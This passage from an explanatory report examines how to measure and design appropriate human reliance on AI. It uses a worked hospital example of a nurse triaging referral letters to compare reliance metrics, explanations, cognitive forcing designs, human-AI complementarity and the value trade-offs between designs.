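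The person must also have something to lose. Jacovi and colleagues looked at seven sets of language tasks that researchers use to study explanations, and judged only two or three suitable for studying trust. In the rest, people could easily do the task themselves or a mistake had no consequences. A trial on old letters puts no patient at risk, so the hospital could base part of the participants' pay on how many letters they mark correctly.

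Next, the hospital should measure trust and distrust separately, using the tested questionnaire with as few changes as possible, and repeat the measurement during the trial. Jacovi and colleagues suggest then changing the system's real quality and measuring again. If trust is warranted, it should rise when the system improves and fall when it gets worse. The hospital could prepare a second version of the software that looks the same on screen but marks only 70% of the letters correctly. It should use this version only on old letters and tell participants about it afterwards.

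Participants need to see enough letters to notice that one version makes more errors. In ten letters, they would see about one error from the better version and three from the worse one, a difference that could easily be luck. In 100 letters, they would see about 12 and 30. They also need to see the specialists' answer after each letter, or they may not recognise the errors. One nurse's answers could change for many reasons, so the trial should include nurses from other hospitals and assign them to versions at random.

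It is worth changing the screen as well, to find out how much trust comes from appearance. The average trust scores might look like this:

| | 88% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain screen | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Polished screen | 5.9 | 5.5 |

In this invented result, the drop in accuracy lowers trust by 0.4 points but the polished screen raises it by 0.9, so the nurses trust the less accurate software with the polished screen more than the more accurate software with the plain one. Much of their trust is therefore unwarranted, and a supplier could increase sales by polishing the screen instead of fixing the errors. Distrust needs a separate table, because a polished screen might raise trust without making the nurses less wary.

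Even if trust rose and fell closely with accuracy, it could still be too high or too low throughout. The questionnaire alone can't show this, because a trust score of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage accuracy. The hospital can also ask the nurses to estimate how many of the next 100 letters of each kind the AI will mark correctly. An estimate is a belief rather than trust itself, but the hospital can compare it directly with the AI's actual accuracy. If the nurses guess 90 for typed letters, where the true figure is 92, and 85 for handwritten ones, where it is 60, they are almost right about typed letters and far too optimistic about handwritten ones. The hospital could then display the AI's record on handwriting next to each handwritten letter and ask the nurses for new estimates a month later.

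## Testing whether people follow the system when they should

A nurse who estimates the AI's accuracy correctly may still not act on what she knows. At the end of a long shift, she may accept its mark on a handwritten letter even though she knows it reads handwriting badly. Questionnaires only moderately predict what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated willingness to rely on an AI system correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. The hospital has to compare the nurse's decisions with the right answers to find out whether she follows the AI when she should.

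A high rate of agreement with the AI is as ambiguous as a high approval rate. If a person's final mark matches the AI's on 94% of letters, she might be accepting whatever it suggests, or she might have reached most of those marks on her own.

### Deciding before and after the advice

A tester can separate these possibilities by having the nurse decide twice. She reads and marks a letter, sees the AI's mark, then keeps her own or changes it. Psychologists had long used this procedure to study how people take advice from one another. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) turned it into a measure of reliance on AI.

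A person's first decision, the AI's advice and the person's final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) compares three ways of labelling them. The traditional view uses only the advice and the final decision. Schemmer and colleagues' appropriateness view covers only cases in which the first decision or the advice was right, but not both. Federico Cabitza and colleagues' dominance view labels all eight and separates helpful from harmful influence.

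The hospital's first trial recorded only final marks, and the nurse and the AI together got 850 of 1,000 letters right. Suppose the hospital repeats the trial in two steps. Before any advice, the nurse and the AI are both right on 730 letters, only the AI is right on 150, only the nurse on 70, and neither on 50. The nurse then sees the AI's marks and revises her own:

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Letters | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
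|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 50 | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 30 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 120 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
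| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 42 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 28 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 730 | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial reliance |

The two zeros assume that she never changes a mark when the AI agrees with her.

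On the traditional view, the nurse over-relied on 92 of the AI's 120 wrong marks (77%). But she had already made the same mistake on 50 of those 120 letters before she saw the AI's mark. She had marked the other 70 correctly, and she gave up the right answer on 42 of them (60%). The traditional view also counts 850 of the AI's 880 right marks (97%) as ones she followed, but she had already given the right mark on 730 of those letters. She had marked 150 letters wrong that the AI marked right, and she followed the AI on 120 of them (80%). Schemmer and colleagues think the distinction also matters ethically, because misleading a person who had the right answer is different from failing to correct one who didn't.

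However, the appropriateness view leaves out cases of agreement, so it misses a possible effect of the AI repeating the nurse's mistake. She may feel reassured and move on from a letter that she would otherwise have read again. A tester could look for this by asking how confident she is before and after she sees each mark.

The dominance view makes it easy to calculate the AI's net effect. The AI helped the nurse on 120 letters and harmed her on 42, and the difference of 78 is her improvement over working alone. However, the view's terms are confusing, because what it calls "beneficial over-reliance" is what Schemmer and colleagues call correct AI reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Anyone comparing rates of "over-reliance" from two studies should therefore check which cases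 each rate includes.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues summarise the four combinations they keep in two scores. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with the person wrong and the AI right in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with the person right and the AI wrong in which the person holds firm. For the nurse, they are:

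- relative AI reliance = 120 / 150 = 0.80
- relative self-reliance = 28 / 70 = 0.40

She gets 730 + 120 + 28 = 878 letters right in the end. That is well above the 800 she got right alone, but two below the 880 the AI would have got right alone, and far below the 950 that at least one of them had right at the start. Her final marks match the AI's on 942 letters, hence the 94%. They agreed on 780 from the start, and she switched to the AI's mark on 162 of the other 220.

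The nurse therefore meets the hospital's criterion for better human performance but not its criterion for complementarity. Schemmer and colleagues go further and count reliance as appropriate only if the human and the AI together do better than either alone. On that definition the nurse needs 881, so holding firm on three more of the 70 letters would make the reliance appropriate. Reporting both scores is more informative than reporting the verdict.

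The two scores have to be read together. Somebody who always follows the AI scores 1 and 0, and somebody who never does scores 0 and 1. When there are only two possible answers, a person who follows the AI at random in any fixed share of disagreements gets scores that add up to about 1. The nurse's scores add up to 1.20, so she can tell good advice from bad, but not very well, because she accepts 80% of the corrections she needs and 60% of those she should refuse. If she had switched her answer on 162 letters at random, about 859 letters would have ended up right, roughly 19 fewer than she achieved.

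The scores also depend on far fewer cases than the trial contains. She held firm in 28 of 70 cases, so her true rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 52%. A trial of 100 letters would include only about seven such cases. To get enough of them, researchers often show more wrong advice than the AI would normally give. Schemmer and colleagues gave each participant 16 cases, chosen so that the AI was wrong on half. This makes the scores easier to estimate, but people may treat an AI that is wrong half the time differently from one that is right on 88% of letters.

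The hospital should also calculate both scores for urgent letters alone, because the overall scores count dangerous mistakes and minor ones equally.

### Following too often or on the wrong letters

The nurse's result leads to contradictory advice. She did worse than the AI alone, so it seems she should follow it more. But most of her mistakes were on the 42 letters where she followed it and should not have, which suggests she should follow it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, noticed the same contradiction in published experiments. They attribute it to a definition that mixes up how often people follow the AI with how well they choose when to follow it.

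They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The nurse's is 162 / 220, or 74%. To judge whether that is too high, they compare her with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. By definition, this decision-maker neither over-relies nor under-relies on the AI, so their reliance level is the appropriate one.

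The calculation needs four figures. The first is the baseline of 880, the better of the results from always following the AI and never following it. The second is the benchmark, the rational decision-maker's result. If that person could tell who was right on every letter, they would follow the AI on 150 of the 220 disagreements (68%), and their result would be 950. The third is the best possible result for someone who follows the AI as often as the nurse does, on 162 of the disagreements. That person would follow it on all 150 where it is right and on 12 where it is wrong, for a result of 938. The fourth is the nurse's actual result, 878.

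| Comparison | Letters lost | Share of the 70 letters that combining could add |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance loss: 950 − 938 | 12 | 17% |
| Discrimination loss: 938 − 878 | 60 | 86% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because the nurse finished below the baseline. She loses some letters by following the AI slightly too often, and five times as many by following it in the wrong cases. A notice telling her to be more sceptical in general would address the first, smaller problem.

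These figures use a benchmark that nobody could reach, because it assumes knowing who was right on every letter. Guo and colleagues treat it as an upper bound and suggest a lower benchmark that groups similar cases together. The hospital could group letters only by whether they are typed. Following the AI on typed letters and the nurse on handwritten ones would get 905 right, as calculated earlier. Suppose 165 of the 220 disagreements concern typed letters. The rational decision-maker would then follow the AI 165 times, three more than the nurse did, so she now appears to rely on it slightly too little. Compared with this benchmark, she gets about two fewer letters right because of under-reliance and about 25 fewer because of poor discrimination. Whether she over-relies depends on the benchmark, but poor discrimination is the bigger problem under both.

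Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had failed to help because they led people to rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Their performance suffered much more because they misjudged which of its answers to accept.

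In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers. No screen design could therefore have produced much complementarity. A hospital can check for this before paying for a trial by counting the letters that only the nurse gets right. If there had been 5 instead of 70, looking for a better way to combine the nurse's and the AI's answers would have made little sense.

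The framework assumes that the final decision is either the person's original answer or the AI's. It does not suit tasks where the person can choose a number between the two estimates or write something new.

### Do explanations help?

Researchers have tested explanations more than any other remedy, expecting that people who can see the AI's reasons will notice when they are bad. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier studies whose results included improvement, harm and no effect.

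In their own experiment, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the rest also saw the words that had influenced it most, highlighted in the text. These explanations raised relative AI reliance from 0.30 to 0.39, a difference that only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Relative self-reliance hardly changed (0.72 and 0.69). Average trust, which participants rated afterwards, was almost the same in both groups, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

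In the study by Schemmer and colleagues, participants who saw no explanations accepted 30% of the corrections they needed and gave up 28% of the right answers that the AI contradicted. This suggests that they were mostly reluctant to change their minds, although Schemmer and colleagues interpret the high self-reliance as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, the figures were 39% and 31%, so participants did distinguish right from wrong advice, but only a little. Final accuracy was 54% without explanations and 56% with them, on a task where guessing would get 50%.

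Later experiments are no more encouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (38%) as without them (40%), and there was no evidence that the explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. If the AI is usually right, an explanation that makes people follow it more will improve their results, even if they learn nothing from the explanation.

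The kind of explanation can affect how people rely on AI. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found higher relative AI reliance when people saw similar examples than when they saw only which features had influenced the AI. However, the groups that saw examples had lower relative self-reliance than people who had no explanation. Links to sources may be more useful than either kind of explanation. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people trust both right and wrong suggestions more, while clickable sources encouraged them to accept right suggestions and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones. This may be because a source gives the reader something to check that the AI did not write.

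The pattern of an AI's mistakes may influence people more than its explanations do. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever with two AI tools. Both tools gave wrong advice in half the cases shown, but one was trained on data with far too many dengue patients, so it suggested dengue far too often. With the balanced tool, average relative AI reliance was 0.55 and relative self-reliance was 0.58. With the unbalanced tool, they were 0.12 and 0.75. Participants seem to have noticed the bias and stopped following the tool's advice, even when it was right. Two systems with the same accuracy can produce very different reliance, so a trial of one is weak evidence of how people will rely on the other.

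### Making people think first

Some designs, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, require effort from the user instead of offering more information. One example is hiding the AI's answer until the user has committed to their own. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, such designs improved appropriate reliance, as did second opinions. Explanations based on examples or influential features had no clear effect, and neither did displaying the AI's uncertainty.

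Each of these entries relies on one to three studies. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 tested novices, mostly people recruited online, and seven used a simulated AI. Many gave participants tasks unrelated to their expertise. An experienced nurse knows more, which helps her catch the AI's mistakes, but she may also be more confident when she is wrong herself. The stakes also differ, and Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people check more carefully when a right answer is worth the effort, as with an email to their boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. Professionals might therefore do better than these volunteers, but few studies have tested them.

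Reducing over-reliance can also increase under-reliance. Suppose committing to her own answer first makes the nurse more stubborn. Her relative self-reliance rises from 0.40 to 0.60, and she gives up only 28 right answers instead of 42. But her relative AI reliance falls from 0.80 to 0.70, so she accepts 105 needed corrections instead of 120. She ends with 877 letters right, one fewer than before. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would report that it had fallen by a third. This is a real danger, because 13 of the 22 studies reported over-reliance as a separate measure and only eight reported under-reliance.

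Guo and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off in data from an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction with the case, while others made their own prediction first. Those who predicted first had a level of reliance closer to what was appropriate, but were slightly worse at choosing which of the AI's predictions to follow.

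This complicates the two-step test, because the test itself makes people think first. If the hospital's everyday screen shows the letter and the AI's mark together, the nurse may follow the AI more at work than she did in the trial. Part of the improvement from 850 to 878 could also be due to the new procedure. The hospital could adopt the two steps permanently, but then the nurse would have to read every letter as carefully as she did before the AI arrived, so the AI would save her no time. Otherwise, the hospital should test a second group with the everyday screen and compare the two groups' final marks.

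The first decision can also become less independent over time. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, people using the biased tool diagnosed dengue more and more often as the trial went on, even before they saw its advice for that patient. After a year with the AI, the nurse's first marks may partly reflect what she has picked up from it. The hospital should measure how well she does alone before it installs the system, because it may not be able to do so later.

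### When the pair does better than either member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of complementarity, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so it covers an earlier generation of systems. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare experiments with different scoring systems. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

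The average conceals a large difference. When people were better than the AI at the task, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
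| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at knowing when to trust their own answer. This fits the example of the nurse, who is less accurate than the AI and brings the pair's result slightly below what the AI would have achieved alone. If the pattern still holds, complementarity should become harder to achieve by this method as AI overtakes people at more tasks. They could not test that, and their analysis left much of the variation between experiments unexplained. In *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance*, Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler identified 24 factors that influence joint performance and one another, so it is not surprising that a design that works in one experiment fails in another.

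In the meta-analysis, performance varied significantly with the kind of task, but not with whether the AI gave explanations or displayed its confidence. Human-AI pairs showed a loss in performance when they had to choose between fixed options, and a gain on creative tasks such as writing or making images. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks was not significant by itself, since it came from only 34 results.

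In over 95% of these systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Other arrangements may work better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research on more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled the diagnoses of several people and several AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models, because people and AI made different mistakes that tended to cancel out.

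The hospital could use disagreement in a similar way. When the nurse and the AI mark a letter differently, one of them must be wrong, and they disagree on 220 letters. If a specialist reviewed those and got 90% right, that would add 198 correct letters to the 730 that the nurse and the AI both got right, for a total of 928, well above the AI's 880. But a specialist would have to review 22% of letters, and nobody would recheck the 50 that the nurse and the AI both got wrong. The hospital should count how many of the disputed letters were urgent before it decides whether the review is worth the specialist's time.

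Some organisations cannot run a two-step trial because the work is too fast or because asking for a first decision would disrupt it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2025) describes a statistical method for comparing people alone, AI alone and people with AI, using either experiments or records of real decisions. At the hospital, the simplest version would be to choose at random which letters display the AI's mark. This would show whether the AI improves the nurse's decisions on average, but not which of her decisions it changed.

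### Drafts and agents

When someone asks a language model to draft a letter, there is usually no first decision to compare with the final one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe further difficulties. The person and the model may exchange a dozen messages, each influencing the next. A draft can be partly right, and the user may keep its argument but reject one of its facts. For advice about a career or a relationship, there may be no agreed right answer.

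They suggest measuring how much of the model's text survives in the finished version, for example by edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. This measures how much people relied on the model, but not whether they were right to. If the nurse changes only one word in a 200-word reply to a family doctor, she may have skimmed it, or she may have read it closely and corrected "two months" to "two weeks".

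They also propose judging reliance by its outcome. Someone who relied on the model would count as relying appropriately if they reached their goal and as over-relying if they failed. This works for tasks without a single right answer, but it doesn't separate bad judgement from bad luck. Following advice that is right 95% of the time may be sensible even when the advice turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues prefer to judge the strategy by what the person could have known at the time, although that is much harder to work out for a conversation than for a letter with two possible marks.

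Testers can measure part of what the two-step test measures by planting errors. They could give the nurse draft replies that each contain ten factual statements, two of them false, and record the share of false statements she corrects and the share of true ones she leaves alone. These shares serve much the same purpose as relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance. To find out whether she would have made the same mistakes without the model, testers would need a second group to write replies from scratch.

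A person using an AI agent may see only the finished result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes shortcuts that experienced developers take when they supervise coding agents, such as treating the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, so a test of people's reliance on agents has to include cases where they fail.

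Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Looks Fine to Me*, with 36 people and a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, faulty in a way that made the automatic checks fail, or faulty in a way the checks did not catch. Participants readily identified the faults that made the checks fail, but they often missed the others and remained highly confident. Some made only general checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

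Looking busy is therefore poor evidence that someone is checking well. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held beforehand, people described long exchanges in which they only told the agent to try again, without reading what it had done. Recording how far each person gets is more useful: whether they check at all, whether the check could reveal the fault, whether they recognise the fault when they see it, and whether they fix it. Someone whose check could not reveal the fault needs better ways of checking, while someone who sees the fault but doesn't recognise it probably needs more training in the work itself.

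A hospital that lets an agent book appointments could test its nurses by planting a booking that goes through normally but sends the patient to the wrong clinic. A booking that ends in an error message would be too easy a test, because a nurse could catch it without looking at the appointment.

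## Why teams with the same principles build different systems

A change that improves one test result often makes another worse, so a hospital could run every test described so far and still not know which design to choose. Two teams that accept the same principles may therefore build very different systems, even if both are competent and sincere.

### How the aims conflict

A person who can overrule an AI system can also make its results worse. In the two-step trial, the nurse could overrule the AI on any letter, and the final marks were slightly worse than the AI's own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models one possible reason. A person and an AI system often draw on the same information, but the person may treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, a mistake known as correlation neglect. If the nurse and the AI both mark a letter urgent because it mentions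 chest pain, her confidence should barely change when she sees the AI's mark, but it may rise a lot.

In the model, a person who correctly allowed for the overlap between the AI's information and their own would always improve on the AI's performance. A person who neglects the overlap helps only until the AI reaches a certain level of ability, after which the AI does better alone. If the overlap is severe, the AI reaches that level as soon as it becomes better than the person. This is a mathematical result, so it doesn't show how often real nurses neglect the overlap. It does suggest that the screen should separate the AI's new information from what the nurse already knew.

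Better reliability can also make people less attentive, because they see fewer errors that remind them to check. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, people checked an AI system's work more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time available and their confidence in it. One participant had grown careless until the AI cited an article that did not exist, which they said "snapped me out of it".

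If the AI marks 120 of 1,000 letters wrongly and the nurse catches 40% of the errors, 72 remain. If an update reduces the errors to 100 but she relaxes and catches only 25%, 75 remain. If the update had reduced the errors to 40, only 36 would remain even if she caught just 10%. When greater reliability makes the nurse less attentive, fewer errors remain only if the improvement is large enough to make up for those she no longer catches.

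A feature that makes answers more convincing may raise trust without helping people notice mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI model's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were right, but by only 5.3 points where the AI was wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant. Such a display would do little to help a nurse catch an AI's errors.

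People involved in the same system may also have different aims. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products with language models. One, who worked on legal software, said his employer cared most about invented answers, while the vendor, users and technical staff might each care about something else. At the hospital, a manager may want to save staff time, the nurse may want enough time to read properly, and a patient may want to know that somebody has read the letter.

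### Two designs for the referral letters

Suppose two hospitals buy the same AI, employ equally good nurses and both promise better care, human control and a trustworthy system. At the first hospital, the nurse reads and marks each of the 1,000 letters, then sees the AI's advice and may revise her mark. With this procedure, which comes from the two-step trial, she marks 878 letters correctly.

The second hospital divides the letters by the AI's confidence scores. The AI alone decides the 700 with the highest scores and gets 679 right. The nurse decides the other 300 without advice and gets 210 right, for a total of 889 correct decisions.

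| | Nurse reads every letter | AI decides the letters it is surest of |
|---|---|---|
| Letters the nurse reads | 1,000 | 300 |
| Reading time, at two minutes a letter | 33 hours | 10 hours |
| Right marks | 878 | 889 |
| Wrong marks on letters that the nurse read | 122 | 90 |
| Wrong marks on letters that nobody read | 0 | 21 |

The second design works because the nurse and the AI each decide the letters they are better at. The nurse gets 210 of her 300 letters right, where the AI would have got 201. On her own she gets 800 of all 1,000 letters right, so she would have got 590 of the AI's 700 right, compared with its 679. The second hospital therefore passes the complementarity test, which the first narrowly fails.

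However, nine letters is a small margin. The results of the two-step trial show that the nurse or the AI, but not both, was right on at least 89 of those 300 letters. If they were equally good at such letters, the nurse would finish nine or more ahead by luck about a fifth of the time. The result would be weaker still if the hospital had tried several ways of dividing the letters and reported the best.

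Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found a similarly small gain when they sent questions to people or to the AI according to confidence. The combination got 69.3% of 952 questions right, about four questions more than the AI alone (68.9%). People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. The participants were volunteers recruited online, so a nurse doing her own job might add more, though even she was right and the AI wrong on only 7% of letters.

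The second design also depends on the AI's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that a similar rule had the highest accuracy in one of its tasks. That result came from reusing answers people had given under another condition, so nobody had worked under the rule. The paper also warns that a model can be wrong with high confidence, and at the second hospital no one would see such an error.

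Two AI systems with nearly the same accuracy may need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

The nurse's 210 right marks are uncertain too, because they come from a trial in which she worked without the AI. She may behave differently if she knows the AI has passed a letter to her. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). They asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute breathing failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, so the AI could give predictions for some of these conditions and withhold them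 for others.

On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when they saw the AI's wrong predictions. When the AI withheld those predictions and notified the clinicians that it was deferring to them, accuracy partly recovered, but they left patients who needed treatment untreated significantly more often than when they worked alone. The effect was greatest among clinicians who had not used AI at work before. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to make sure that the AI withheld every wrong prediction, whereas a real system would let some through.

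At the second hospital, the nurse could make the equivalent mistake by reading "the AI is unsure" as a hint that a letter is probably routine. If this led her to mark just nine letters wrong that she would otherwise have marked right, the design would do no better than the AI alone. The hospital should therefore test her with the messages she will see at work, and count missed urgent letters separately.

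### The value judgement behind the choice

Both hospitals can call their designs human-centred. The first can cite Xu's requirement that people keep the final say, since the nurse can change any mark before the hospital acts on it. The second can cite Shneiderman's emphasis on better performance, because its design gets more letters right and saves about 23 hours of reading, which the nurse could spend phoning patients.

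Each design also fails part of the draft specification. The first misses the complementarity target. In the second, the nurse has no control over 700 of the marks, and the AI passes her 30% of the letters, above the hospital's limit of 10%.

The two hospitals disagree about whether each patient is entitled to have a person read their letter, even if this makes the final marks slightly less accurate overall. The first believes patients have this right, so it accepts 11 more wrong marks per 1,000 letters and the extra hours. The second disagrees because it values human reading only when it leads to better decisions.

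More data could change the drawbacks of either answer but could not settle which to choose. If most of the 21 unseen errors were urgent letters marked routine, the second hospital would have to reconsider its design, since it chose that design to help patients. If the AI improved until it made only one such error, the first hospital would be giving up more to keep its principle but might still think that worthwhile.

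The first hospital should not exaggerate what its patients receive. Its nurse read all 122 letters that ended up with the wrong mark, so having a human reader did not protect those patients. The patients do have someone who knows their letter and can answer for the decision, but this is valuable only if the hospital lets them contact her.

As a compromise, the second hospital could have a person check a random tenth of the 700 letters. The sample would contain about two of the 21 errors on average, and over time these checks would help the hospital notice if the AI got worse. But nobody would check the other 630 patients' letters, so this would not satisfy someone who thinks every patient is entitled to a human reader.

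Worries about responsibility can determine which system a team builds before anyone compares accuracy. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies for *To LLM, or Not to LLM*. Participants readily accepted a language model as a tool that made suggestions, because a person was clearly responsible for the result, but they hesitated when it contributed to decisions like a teammate. Some teams could not establish who would be accountable, so they gave up systems they knew might perform well. Others narrowed the model's task or added a review step, and one engineer said the breakthrough was "making the role clearer".

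A clear role benefits patients if the responsible person can prevent mistakes. Otherwise, it may benefit only the company, by giving it someone to blame. The interviews record how teams justify their designs but don't measure whether the designs with clearer roles worked better. The second hospital could address the same concern without adding a reader, by making a named manager responsible for the AI's 700 decisions, with the power to suspend the system.

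### What practitioners specify and what users want

Large companies have published plenty of advice on human-centred AI, but development teams apply it unevenly. *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2023) compared guidelines from Google, Microsoft and Apple with research on software requirements, then surveyed 29 people experienced in building AI systems.

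| Kind of requirement | Respondents who specify it, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| What the AI should do | 21 |
| Data | 15 |
| Qualities of the AI system, such as fairness or transparency | 7 |
| User experience and interface | 7 |
| Ethics | 6 |
| None at all | 3 |

Six respondents said they did not consider feedback and user control when setting requirements. Four did not consider explainability and trust, and four did not consider errors. Only 12 selected the question of whether AI was a suitable solution. A team that never writes down how users can correct the AI will still give users some control, but a programmer may decide how much while building the screen.

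The survey is small, and 16 of the respondents had worked as researchers. It also asked people to tick items they thought teams should address or already did, which mixes opinion with practice. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that requirements should cover all the guidelines they listed, partly because at least one respondent ticked each one, which is weak support for such a long list. The figures for what respondents left out are more useful.

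Developers may also work hard on things that matter less to users. Bingley, Curtis and colleagues (2023), in *Where is the human in human-centered AI?*, asked 75 developers and 130 users open questions about their priorities and experiences. Developers were concerned with ethics, privacy and security, which were not major themes in users' answers. AI's social impact was a defining feature of users' good experiences but less of a priority for developers. Both groups cared about whether the AI worked well. Users were more concerned with being understood by AI than with understanding it.

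This suggests that a team could satisfy its own checklist and still disappoint its users. For example, a patient who describes chest pain as "a tight feeling" might care more that the system recognises the symptom than that it explains its score. People seldom mention safeguards when describing a good experience, so this is not a reason for developers to stop protecting privacy.

Research offers teams less practical help than the number of publications suggests. *Framing the Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Concepts and Methods* (Bevilacqua, Bailoni and colleagues, 2025) reviews 14 studies published between 2018 and 2023, selected from 1,035 records. It concludes that the field's principles are often vague and difficult to implement. Six of the 14 studies used trustworthiness as a design principle, but only one used reliability. Eight described their design methods, which were mostly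 familiar ones from user-centred design, such as interviews and invented user profiles. No study compared methods, so a team could not learn from them which method works best.

The review probably missed relevant work because it searched three databases but not the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes much of the research in HCI. Its 14 studies are therefore better evidence that guidance is hard to find and apply than of how much guidance exists.

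### Five causes of the differences

Some teams differ because they have not defined their terms. A participant in the interviews by van der Maden and colleagues called a meeting to clarify what colleagues wanted to evaluate. The designers, product managers and technical staff were talking about users' experience, while the AI engineers meant something else. They settled on "groundedness", meaning whether an answer follows from the customer's documents, because people objected to it least. The same word can also mean different things in different products. A filter for "appropriate" language that suits an office assistant may not suit a music catalogue, where offensive words appear in lyrics and artists' names.

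A team that shares a definition also needs a measure, a threshold and a plan for what to do with the result. When the same participant asked what would happen if groundedness scored only 0.5, the best answer she got was that the team would watch for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad score could lead the company to withdraw the product. Of the 19 interviewees, 17 had difficulty turning results into improvements. One team learned from a tester that its chatbot sounded patronising, but did not know whether to change the chatbot's instructions, the length of its replies or something else.

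Other differences come from conflicting interests, which better definitions cannot remove. The two hospitals could agree on exactly what "control" means and how to measure it, and still disagree about whether 11 right marks are worth more than a human reader for every patient. Teams can check for this cause by working with the same definitions, measures and data. If they still choose different designs, they probably have different priorities or serve different people.

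Commercial pressure can override a team's own findings. One interviewee said that when they presented problems late in a project, the company released the product anyway and never returned to the problems. Another said that early in a project, user research mattered only insofar as it helped win more funding. Users feel the pressure too. A participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues said that people who did not use AI would fall behind those who did, though another felt that his coding skills were "getting rusty".

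Finally, two systems that start out the same may diverge after release. Suppose the second hospital lets the AI decide every letter on which it reports more than 90% confidence. The supplier then installs a new model that tends to report higher confidence, and the number of such letters rises from 700 to 850. The nurse now reads half as many letters as before. Control has moved from her to the AI, although nobody at the hospital chose this. In the survey by Ahmad and colleagues, only 14 of the 29 respondents selected monitoring the system over time to check that it was still optimising for the right thing.

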